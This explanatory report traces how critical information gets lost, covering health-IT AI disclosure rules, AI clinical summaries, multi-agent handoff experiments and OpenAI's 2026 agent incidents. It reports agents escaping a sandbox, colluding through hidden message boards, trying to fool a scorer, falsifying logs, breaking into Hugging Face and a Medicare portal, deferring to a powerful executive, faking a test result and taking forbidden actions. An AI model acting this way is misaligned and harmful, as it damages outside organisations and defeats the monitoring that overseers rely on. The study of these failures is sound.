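In January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 began requiring software companies to share some of what they know. The same federal office had issued the rule in the Federal Register (2024) a year earlier. It applied to federally certified electronic health records, which more than 96% of hospitals use, according to National Law Review.

A company that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to let users see 31 pieces of information about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, lists what the attributes covered. The second column gives examples for a sepsis model.

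| Subject | What a hospital might learn |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the model and who paid for it |
| Intended use | Whether it is meant for emergency patients, patients on the wards or both |
| Known risks and limits | That early scores are unreliable without a blood count |
| Training data | Which hospitals' patients it learned from |
| Validation and performance | How the developer tested it, and with what results |
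| Maintenance | How the developer will monitor and update it |

The rule also required the software to let selected users edit the attributes, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A hospital could therefore add its own test results, and the next person to look up the model would see them beside the developer's. Companies had to assess and manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish information on how they did so.

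If the rule had existed in 2018, Epic would have had to show hospitals its performance figures and how it had obtained them. A specialist might have noticed the billing codes and asked for a better test. The figures would not have included the AUC of 0.63, because nobody had measured it. The rule gave hospitals access to what the seller knew, but they still had to test the model on their own patients and make somebody responsible for doing it.

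Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*. On 29 December 2025, about a year after companies had to start complying, the federal office proposed to abolish the source attributes as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office said the attributes had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

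There is little evidence either way on whether clinicians used the information. A year is a short time to demonstrate a benefit, and counting the doctors who opened the page would miss much of the value. A doctor on a night shift is unlikely to read 31 attributes before responding to an alert. The committee that buys the model and sets its threshold might read them once, and its decision would affect every later patient. The California Attorney General (2026) defended the requirement by comparing it to a nutrition label. The comparison describes the requirement's purpose well but doesn't show that anyone read the information.

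The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the requirement as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, even though its members would have benefited from any savings that software companies passed on. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools without standard information. In response to the broader complaint about shifting costs, ONC said that customers were probably already paying for the features it was removing from certification, and might now see what each one cost. But in its own analysis, ONC assumes that companies will invest their savings in new technology rather than directly reduce prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

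ONC also argued that companies will keep offering widely used features without a legal requirement. This is plausible for a feature such as recording a patient's family history, because doctors would complain if it disappeared. It is less convincing for disclosures, because a hospital will not complain about the absence of a warning it has never seen. A common standard would also save work. If 95 organisations use the same model, its developer can describe it once for all of them, instead of each purchasing department trying to work out what to ask.

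The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, was milder than the proposal in most respects. ONC removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. But it abolished all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, effective 28 December 2026. Companies may still have obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule. A proposal could come before the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

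In the meantime, a hospital can ask for the same 31 items in its contract. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is also less likely to test the model itself.

### What AI-written summaries leave out

Hospitals are also adopting AI that writes text. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed hospitals were using generative AI within their records system, and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. One use is summarising a consultation or a hospital stay. A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient, but to find out what a summary left out, someone has to read the original, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

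For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained something invented, and that the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

The second percentage represents 1,712 omissions, or almost four per note. It sounds small because a transcript has so many sentences. The doctors classed 286 of the omissions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is nearly two major omissions for every three notes. Invented statements were more likely than omissions to be major, but only 84 were, so most major errors were omissions.

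These totals combine 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures, some of which worked much better than others, so they do not measure the performance of a finished product. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells such software. The team reported that its best versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people.

Doctors also leave things out, so the fairest test compares their summaries with the AI's. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) had doctors review summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a language model had written them. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete, and they averaged 2.9 errors each, including omissions, compared with 1.8 in the doctors' summaries. The reviewers judged individual errors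 in both kinds of summary about equally unlikely to cause harm, but neither study followed patients to see whether harm occurred.

The doctor who held a consultation can still notice an omission in the note before signing it. The family doctor who receives a discharge summary usually wasn't at the hospital, so they don't have that chance, and neither does an AI agent that uses the summary as the starting point for another task.

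## Experiments on what AI agents lose when they report to one another

When one AI agent writes a summary for another, people may never compare it with the original, so it is hard to tell from ordinary work how much such summaries lose. Researchers can measure the loss by building an artificial workplace in which they know every fact at the start and keep every message. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft Research, built five small office workflows with AI agents in all the staff roles and ran them on ten language models from seven companies.

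### A discount that nobody approved

One workflow concerns a customer who wants 18% off the price of renewing a contract.

1. In a meeting, a finance manager mentions a personal inclination to support the discount. Only the pricing committee can approve it. The committee is not at the meeting, and nobody has sent it a request.
2. An agent reads the transcript of the meeting and writes a summary. No later agent sees the transcript.
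3. One agent enters the deal in the customer database, which has a status field with four options and room for a note of 200 characters. Another adds the deal to the sales forecast.
4. A fourth agent drafts an email to the customer.
5. A fifth agent, acting as the sales representative, sends the draft, edits it or holds it back.

A sixth agent can take the request to the committee if another agent asks.

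Ma and colleagues ran this 150 times, testing each model three times on each of five versions of the workflow. In 38 runs (25.3%), the agents sent an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. The agents sent no email in about 50 runs, so roughly 38% of the emails they sent were wrong.

The table gives the share of records at each step that misstated epistemic status and the share that misstated decision status. Epistemic status here means that the only support was one manager's tentative view. Decision status means whether the company had decided.

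| Record | Epistemic status wrong | Decision status wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First summary | 93.8% | 2.1% |
| Customer database | 54.9% | 28.7% |
| Sales forecast | 54.5% | 25.3% |
| Draft email | 37.0% | 22.0% |
| Email sent to the customer | 36.0% | 25.0% |

Nearly every first summary left out the manager's doubts, but only 3 of 146 got the decision wrong. The decision most often became wrong at the next step, in 41 runs, when an agent recorded it in the database. The agent had to choose one of four statuses, and none fit a request that one manager favoured and the committee had not seen. The database had no equivalent of the "not assessed" mark on the Joint Staff's status charts. Uncertainty absorption at the first step probably made this error more likely, because an agent that has never read of the doubts has less reason to pick a cautious status.

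Later agents stopped many of the errors. At least one record went wrong in 96 runs, but in 60 of those the error never reached the customer. The sales agent's decision about whether to send the email stopped the error in 35 of the 60. The workflow therefore depended heavily on one check near the end, made by an agent that could not see the database.

The agents sent fewer wrong emails after two of the four changes to the basic version, though with 30 runs per version, chance could explain any of the differences. When the end of the quarter was 120 days away instead of 18, they sent 5 wrong emails, down from 9 in the basic version. But they also sent fewer emails overall, and 38% of those were wrong, compared with 43% before. With a rule to prefer the less committal of two conflicting records, the agents also sent 5 wrong emails, but did not send fewer emails overall. The other two versions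 produced 19 wrong emails in 60 runs, about the same rate as the basic one. One added four fields to the database, and in the other, any mention of a large discount triggered a query to the approver.

The 25.3% comes from one invented deal, so it cannot be used to estimate how often AI agents mislead customers. Each model had only 15 runs, which is too few to rank them. Their results ranged from one wrong email (Grok 4.3) to nine (DeepSeek V3.2). Another AI model judged whether each record was accurate. It had to quote the passage it relied on, and a program checked that the quotation was genuine, but the judge could still have misread the passage.

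### Deference to a powerful executive

In a second workflow, any agent that looked for the critical fact could find it. A payment system had failed for 47 minutes because the company's own engineers had cut the number of database connections from 200 to 20. Internal errors appeared in the logs about two minutes before the first error at an outside vendor. A colleague nevertheless reported that the vendor had caused the failure, and an AI agent had to investigate and write the official account.

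Ma and colleagues varied which colleague blamed the vendor, with 120 runs for each. The agent repeated this false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the agent's work. Agents also opened fewer records when the vice-president was involved. They closed these cases fastest, in about 36 minutes on average against 43 or 44 for the others, and missed the fewest deadlines. A manager who judged the agents by how quickly they closed cases would have preferred the runs with the most false reports.

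To separate the effects of rank and power, the researchers ran another 48 cases in which an engineer or a vice-president made the same claim, with or without control over the agent's staffing and evaluation. Power raised the share of wrong conclusions by 25 percentage points, but with only 12 runs per combination, this could be chance (p = 0.07). The more senior title alone did not raise the share. The researchers had also designed the test so that opening a restricted record to check the claim used up time and, if the colleague had power, counted against the agent's simulated career. The agents may have been responding to those penalties much as an employee would.

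### Missing reviewers and missing evidence

Another workflow tested whether the agent approving a contract would learn who had reviewed it. An agent had to choose someone to review a software contract, and only the legal reviewer had access to the company policies needed to spot the most serious problem, a clause on where the supplier could store data. The agent chose someone else in 149 of 240 runs. It then condensed the review into a standard summary with no field for the reviewer's name or role. The approving agent received that information in only 9 runs, so it usually could not tell whether the legal reviewer had read the contract.

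Agents also sometimes had the critical fact and failed to act on it. In a workflow with five customer-service agents, each could pay a customer up to $20, but company policy capped a customer's total at $40 per quarter. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs. This resembles the bank whose three subsidiaries each lend to the same company without anyone adding up the loans, except that the agents could look up earlier payments. In one run, the customer had already received $40. The billing agent read the payment history and paid another $10, and the next agent read that the total was now $50 and paid $15 more.

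Ma and colleagues list thirteen risks but tested only five. They did not test "incomplete evidence transfer", in which the decision maker receives neither the relevant evidence nor any sign that something is missing. In their example, a launch summary gives an overall pass rate and lists "no critical blocker", and the reviewer, who cannot see the failed tests, approves the release. Of the thirteen risks, this one most closely matches how a decision-critical fact disappears from a report, but the experiments did not measure how often it happens.

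### Warnings that lose their force

Agents can also pass on a fact without making clear how it should affect the next decision. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that must be met before anyone acts. In one example, an agent checks a request to send a document outside the company and notes that the security team has not approved it. The record passed to the next agent still mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that someone can complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

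Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 cases on six model setups. In every case the first agent correctly identified the obstacle, so any later failure came from the handoff or from the agent that acted on it.

| How the requirement reached the next agent | Requirement weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| In its original form | 0% | 0% |
| In a shorter record that kept the same fields | 27.8% | 0% |
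| As a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| After repeated descriptions of the matter as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| As something for another person to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| After several simulated rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarising damaged the most records, but agents took about twice as many forbidden actions when the requirement was left for another person to resolve as they did after repeated summarising. Agents may still act cautiously on a vague record, but being told that a problem belongs to someone else gives them a reason to go ahead.

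The acting agent took forbidden actions partly because of its instructions. The researchers told it to treat the record as authoritative, to stop for an explicit obstacle and not to stop for a mere caveat. Once a requirement had become a caveat, an agent following these instructions would go ahead. The middle column is therefore better evidence about handoffs, although the researchers chose conditions that they expected to weaken requirements.

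*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies phrases that limit how the next reader may use a fact. For example, someone arranging a meeting may need to know that a colleague is unavailable at three o'clock, but not that the colleague is seeing an immigration lawyer. The phrases include privacy restrictions such as "do not include in the final report" and expressions of doubt such as "not confirmed".

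In one experiment, models summarised 36 workplace situations, written for the study, for another agent. An AI judge then scored how well each summary preserved the limiting phrases and the practical facts, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all intact). With a limit of 25 words, the score for limiting phrases fell from 0.95 to 0.69 for GPT-5-mini, from 0.88 to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and from 0.92 to 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. The score for facts stayed at 0.97 or above for all three models. Between 25% and 39% of the limiting phrases disappeared entirely, while none of the facts did.

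A limit of 25 words is severe, and at 40 words GPT-5-mini still scored 0.92. But the pattern matters more than the exact numbers, because a reader who checks a short summary for the times, names and decisions will find them all. The judge's scores seem fairly reliable, since they matched human ratings on 92 of 100 sampled items. The invented situations may have understated the problem, since the score for phrases under compression was only 0.28 when Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 cases that other researchers had written.

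Wang and colleagues tested whether models cut restrictions first because they treat them as background. Labelling the same phrases "instructions" instead of "context" changed the score by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. The researchers do not claim to know why the phrases disappear.

### Summaries of summaries

In the experiments described so far, the first agent could see the critical fact. Sometimes no single person can, because the fact becomes visible only when someone compares several cases. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to work out. In one, the player must set two dials to match a pair of lamps and press two buttons in time, with no explanation on the screen. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 5.

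Liu compared one agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each. Each agent passed the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: the player changes, the notes are short, and each writer sees only the last note and one new game. Liu used two further arrangements to separate the effects of these differences. The table shows the average scores in later attempts for one model, gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten games where it lost the most.

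| What each player received | What the writer of the note had seen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of 300 characters | The records of all games so far | 3.47 |
| The records of all earlier games | Nobody wrote a note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games | Nobody wrote a note | 4.24 |

A new player with the full records did as well as the one that had played throughout, so changing the player caused none of the loss. Limiting notes to 300 characters lowered the score by about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for gpt-6-astra and 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. These figures come from the games that were hardest for each model to hand over. On all 56 games, gpt-6.1-sol lost much less, 0.64 points in total, and regained 0.39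 points of that when writers could see the records.

The agents' notes left out rules because the writers had not yet worked them out, not because the length limit was too tight. For every game, Liu had written a note that stated all the rules within the limit. If an agent's note stated a rule correctly, the next note usually did too (89% of the time for gpt-6.1-sol). But if a rule was missing, the next writer supplied it only 14% of the time. One game rarely contains enough evidence to work out a missing rule, and earlier writers had dropped observations that meant nothing to them at the time, just as a manager may leave out one weak test result without knowing of another.

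### A measure of what a summary loses

Information theory has an exact expression for the loss. Let Y be the outcome that matters, H the full history of the case and M the message that the next reader receives. The loss is

I(Y; H | M),

which mathematicians call the conditional mutual information. It is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who has read only M, minus the uncertainty that would remain if that person read H as well. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe a theorem by Ao and colleagues according to which this is exactly what a group of agents loses by communicating through messages, provided that the group's score depends on how accurate its probabilities are.

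For the company deciding whether to release a system, Y is whether the system is flawed (5% are) and H is the result of the safety test (one sixth fail, including all the flawed ones). Before the test, the uncertainty about a flaw is 0.286 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A system that passes is certainly sound, which leaves no uncertainty. A system that fails has a 30% chance of a flaw, which leaves 0.881 bits. Averaged over all systems, the uncertainty after the test is one sixth of 0.881, or 0.147 bits. The test result therefore removes 0.139 bits, about half of the original uncertainty. If M is "review complete" whatever the result, the reader loses all of this information.

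| What happened | Information lost | Average cost of the omission per decision |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives the result in one word, "passed" or "failed" | 0 bits | 0 |
| The report omits the result of the good test | 0.14 bits | 3.8 |
| The report omits the result of the weaker test, which 60% of systems fail | 0.04 bits | 0 |

A one-word report can keep everything that bears on Y, even if the test produced a thousand pages. The last row shows why the measure differs from harm, since it counts how far the probabilities would move even when the decision would stay the same.

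Nobody can calculate this number for most real reports, because the outcome is still unknown and the history may be incomplete. The theorem also assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the whole history. Anchan and Sen object to that assumption because language models tend to make more mistakes as their input grows. They tested one model on a long task of reconciling a ledger. At 20, 50 and 100 steps, fresh agents that each did five steps and then passed on a short note got better results than a single agent doing all the work.

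Their result is compatible with Liu's, because the records of a few short games are easier to read in full than a long ledger. A manager faces the same choice between a summary that has lost information and a log too long to read properly. Keeping the log available to whoever writes the next summary helps, even if nobody else reads it.

### Withholding information by design

All of these experiments treat lost information as a failure. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model, with no experiment, and describes a case in which a firm might want its AI assistant to withhold some information.

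Two regional managers each decide how far to expand or cut their operations. Each knows the local conditions and prefers a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. The assistant knows the company's overall forecast. Before the managers decide, it tells them both something about the forecast, then passes each manager's report to the other unchanged.

A precise forecast helps managers plan, but it can also give them a reason to exaggerate. If a manager knows that conditions call for a large response, claiming to want an even larger one may lead the other manager to plan for a larger one too. Once managers exaggerate, their reports no longer show what they want. The firm may therefore do better if the assistant gives only a range, such as saying that demand will grow by 4% to 8% when it knows the figure is 7%. The managers then plan with a less exact number but keep reporting honestly.

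This holds only when matching the two plans is not very important. When it is, the firm prefers to disclose the whole forecast. Even when blurring the forecast is best for the firm, it can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked directly without one. Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human go-between could do the same, so the argument doesn't depend on AI.

The managers in this model make decisions without a fact that the firm has. But they know the assistant's policy, so a manager who hears a range knows that a more exact figure exists. In the discount workflow, the sales agent had no such clue that a doubt had disappeared. An organisation that withholds information deliberately can at least tell people what kind of information it is withholding.

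### Repairs that researchers have tested

Passing a requirement on as a fixed record that agents can't rephrase worked well in the one study that tested it directly. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs and restored four items: an instruction to stop, the condition still to be met, the person who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. Across two acting models, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to none. The instruction to stop was the only item whose absence still led to forbidden actions, which occurred in 7% of runs when just the other three items were restored. In a related test, restoring the instruction alone prevented all forbidden actions, while restoring the condition alone barely helped.

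They also tried leaving the record as it was and telling the acting agent to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95% of the records were still damaged. Anyone who judged this workflow by its results would think it was sound, but the next agent to use the same record without that instruction would be as likely to take forbidden actions as the first agent was before it was told to check.

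Precise wording and separate fields also helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which gave an agent a sensitive fact with different warnings and counted how often it disclosed the fact. Telling GPT-5-mini to "use discretion" helped only a little, reducing disclosures from 44 to 35 in 48 runs. "Please consider not disclosing" reduced them to 6, and a plain statement that the fact was confidential reduced them to 2. When each fact came with a list of the people allowed to see it, the two main models disclosed nothing in 48 runs each, and the third made 4 disclosures.

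The researchers filled in those lists themselves with the correct answers. When 5% of the entries were wrong, the main models disclosed the fact 2 or 3 times in 48, and when 30% were wrong, they disclosed it 11 to 15 times. A real organisation would need a person or program to fill in the list accurately.

A fixed record can preserve only what somebody has already recognised as important. When Liu asked some writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, the next players scored no better with notes of the same length (1.57 compared with 1.65). Longer notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, apparently because writers had room for observations they could not yet explain. When writers were given the original records, notes a fifth as long raised the score nearly as much.

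Ma and colleagues had AI agents carry out the repairs too. One agent read the log of a failed run and identified where it went wrong, a second changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then ran each repaired workflow 20 times on a single model. For the payment failure, the repair required an independent check of the evidence before anyone could file the official report. Across the 20 runs, the agents completed every report and never falsely blamed the vendor. That is encouraging, but a workflow that still failed 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing all 20 runs.

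The repaired discount workflow still failed in 3 of 20 runs (15%). Ma and colleagues list this next to 10 failures in 20 earlier runs, but they selected those runs for the diagnosis, with a set number of failures among them, so the 50% does not show how often the workflow normally failed. The main experiment is a better comparison, with a failure rate of 25% of runs, or about 38% of the emails sent. The 38% is the closer match because the repaired workflow sent an email every time. Even this comparison is rough, because the main experiment used ten models and the retest used one. With only 20 runs, the failure rate after the repair could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. In 12 of the 17 successful runs, the auditing agent also reported some other problem.

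The repairs depend on an accurate diagnosis, so Ma and colleagues tested whether a person could check what the auditing agent reported. They gave two versions of the agent the logs of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure. One version had to name the step behind each finding and quote it word for word, while the other wrote in free text.

| | With cited steps | Free text |
|---|---|---|
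| Known failures detected | 44 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Findings that a program could trace to the log | 80 of 81 | 42 of 87 |

Citing steps hardly changed how many failures the agent detected, but it made them possible to look up afterwards. The European Central Bank sought the same benefit when it asked banks to trace figures to their source systems. A genuine quotation does not prove that a finding is correct. The agent also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a known failure, and some of those reports may be false alarms. The requirement was not enough for every model, since auditing by Grok 4.20 Reasoning revealed only 18 of the 44 failures.

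The same auditor checked 100 logs from other research groups' agent systems and found the problem outside these invented offices too. In one log, an agent could not run a software test because a component was missing, so it reported the output it expected. The planning agent treated this as a real result and declared the software fix verified. The systems were working on standard research tasks, so the logs do not show how agents perform in a company, but nobody had designed the systems to lose information.

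### Comparisons with people

None of the workplace experiments gave the same task to a chain of human employees, so their error rates cannot show whether replacing people with agents makes reports better or worse. Six people handling a discount request may also turn a manager's remark into an approval. The comparison of hospital discharge summaries by doctors and by a language model covered only the writing of the summary, not any later handoffs.

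Liu modelled the comparison between a chain and a single player on an earlier experiment with people. According to Liu, Tessler and colleagues had chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games in 2021. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives, which is better than the AI chains did. But the people played different games, where a route that one player passed on still worked for the next. In Liu's games, the starting position changed every time, so only the rules were useful to the next player, and many games took more than one attempt to understand. Liu's games also have a graphical version for people, so researchers could test human and AI chains on the same problems.

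## OpenAI's agents in 2026: who knew what, and when

In the last section's experiments, agents worked in invented offices where researchers knew every fact in advance. In 2026 OpenAI had to work out from its own logs what its agents had done to other organisations. In July, agents that it was testing for hacking ability escaped from an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June, but OpenAI did not find out until August.

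OpenAI described the July attack in a technical report published in August. The best record of the Medicare case is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out their contents in a timeline.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI, its staff noticed something wrong three times before the attack.

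| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's account mentions no escalation |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal service as a message board | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
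| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the same service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

By 8 July agents were online again and had started a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

The responders on 27 June knew the fact that was critical to the decision, which was that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". By then the finding was more than a week old, and the leaders were dealing with a much more serious problem in the same service.

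OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could take several specialist teams. Security staff usually want to know whether an intruder has got in, so the strange activity probably looked explained once they had traced it to one of the company's own tests. In July they treated the problem as faulty software and reported the flaw to the supplier. That was sensible, but it did not deal with agents that would look for another way to communicate.

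Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out came from experiments that started on 8 July. The people who most needed the finding were therefore those planning the next tests. An escalation in May could have achieved more, because OpenAI was still training the model mainly responsible for the attack. Some of that training took place while the agents had a message board and internet access, and OpenAI's reviewers later found that training had rewarded this kind of unauthorised cooperation.

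Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the May observation among several missed chances. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Warnings that averages could hide

After the attack, OpenAI searched the logs of a training run that had contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply. OpenAI measured this too late for anyone to act on it, but even with weekly reports, a manager who received only the total would have seen no reason to worry.

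Test scores could have hidden another clue, that some tasks might be impossible. The hacking test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. A model that solves half the tasks scores 50% whether the rest are difficult or impossible. The difference mattered because agents that could not solve a task often looked for ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may be solvable, but a list of tasks that every model had failed would have given OpenAI a reason to check them. The test's creators had also warned that some tasks might be impossible.

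### How OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity in the company's systems. Nobody connected this with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the network name of an OpenAI computer during its own investigation.

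Each company therefore had part of the answer, and they had all of it within a day of sharing what they knew. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to detect it. It then gave notice very quickly, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the public statement, in which OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had disclosed the incident first and said it was releasing "preliminary findings" to help defenders.

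The discovery was also partly luck. Agents set off the alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and that attack had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without it, OpenAI might have gone on for longer as a concerned customer of Hugging Face, unaware that its own agents were involved.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand complete transcripts and took no payment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

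The outside investigators did not examine who at OpenAI knew what. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticised OpenAI for dictating these terms. The account of the warnings in May, June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is probably accurate where it embarrasses the company, as the JPMorgan task force's account was, but no outsider has checked whether there were other warnings.

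OpenAI wrote that the agents were searching online for solutions to the test. Even from the limited review, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The two accounts also differ on whether the logs are reliable. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the record showed a different action from the one the agent had taken. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had seen affected the logs its monitors and scorers use. Both statements could be true if they refer to different copies of the logs. Anyone who traces a statement back to a log needs to know whether an agent could change that copy, because an altered log can't show that the statement is true.

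### The Medicare statistics portal

The portal holds aggregate figures for researchers, not patients' files. An OpenAI agent visited it during an internal test on researching medical spending. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in and obtained non-public material. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

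| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the reported weakness is real, and the head of information security alerts other technology executives |
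| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

About 92 days passed between the breach and the day the Prime Minister's office heard of it.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days | Nobody, although OpenAI's logs contained it |
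| Internal record to email | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | OpenAI, and from the second day some staff at Services Australia |

The first period is detection lag and the other two are notification lag. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest, so the detection lag may have been a little shorter and OpenAI's delay in reporting it a little longer.

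The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence of access to patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agents' contact with three other Australian government sites seemed entirely normal. But for 29 days OpenAI knew of a weakness that Services Australia could not repair because the agency did not know about it.

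### Searching billions of runs

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No team could read that many. At one second per run, one person would need 63 years to get through 2 billion.

A company in this position has to let software pick out the suspicious runs. If the software wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 of the 2 billion runs, it will produce 20,000 false alarms, and 20 reviewers, at ten minutes per alarm, will need about four weeks to clear them. If the runs include ten real break-ins and the software flags eight, about one flag in 2,500 will be real, and the reviewers will not see the other two break-ins.

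The Medicare breach was probably harder to find than this suggests. OpenAI had improved its search for the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack, in which agents that should have been offline reached the internet. The Medicare agent was supposed to research a question online, so a visit to a government website would have looked normal until someone examined what it did there. AI reviewers can also be too trusting. Wijk told The Indian Express that the models his team used to analyse transcripts were "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasons for what they had done.

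But most of the 54-day detection lag came from OpenAI not looking, rather than from the number of runs. OpenAI started the review after 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By then the Medicare breach was a month old, and the search took at most about three weeks more. Before the attack, OpenAI had mainly monitored agents that wrote code for its staff, and paid less attention to agents in training and tests.

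Services Australia had much less data to search, only the records of one website, but it did not notice the break-in either. Albanese promised that the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

A search like this also never quite ends, which is one reason incidents were still coming to light in late September. Another reason is that OpenAI had not announced some of the incidents it already knew about.

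### The 29 days before the email

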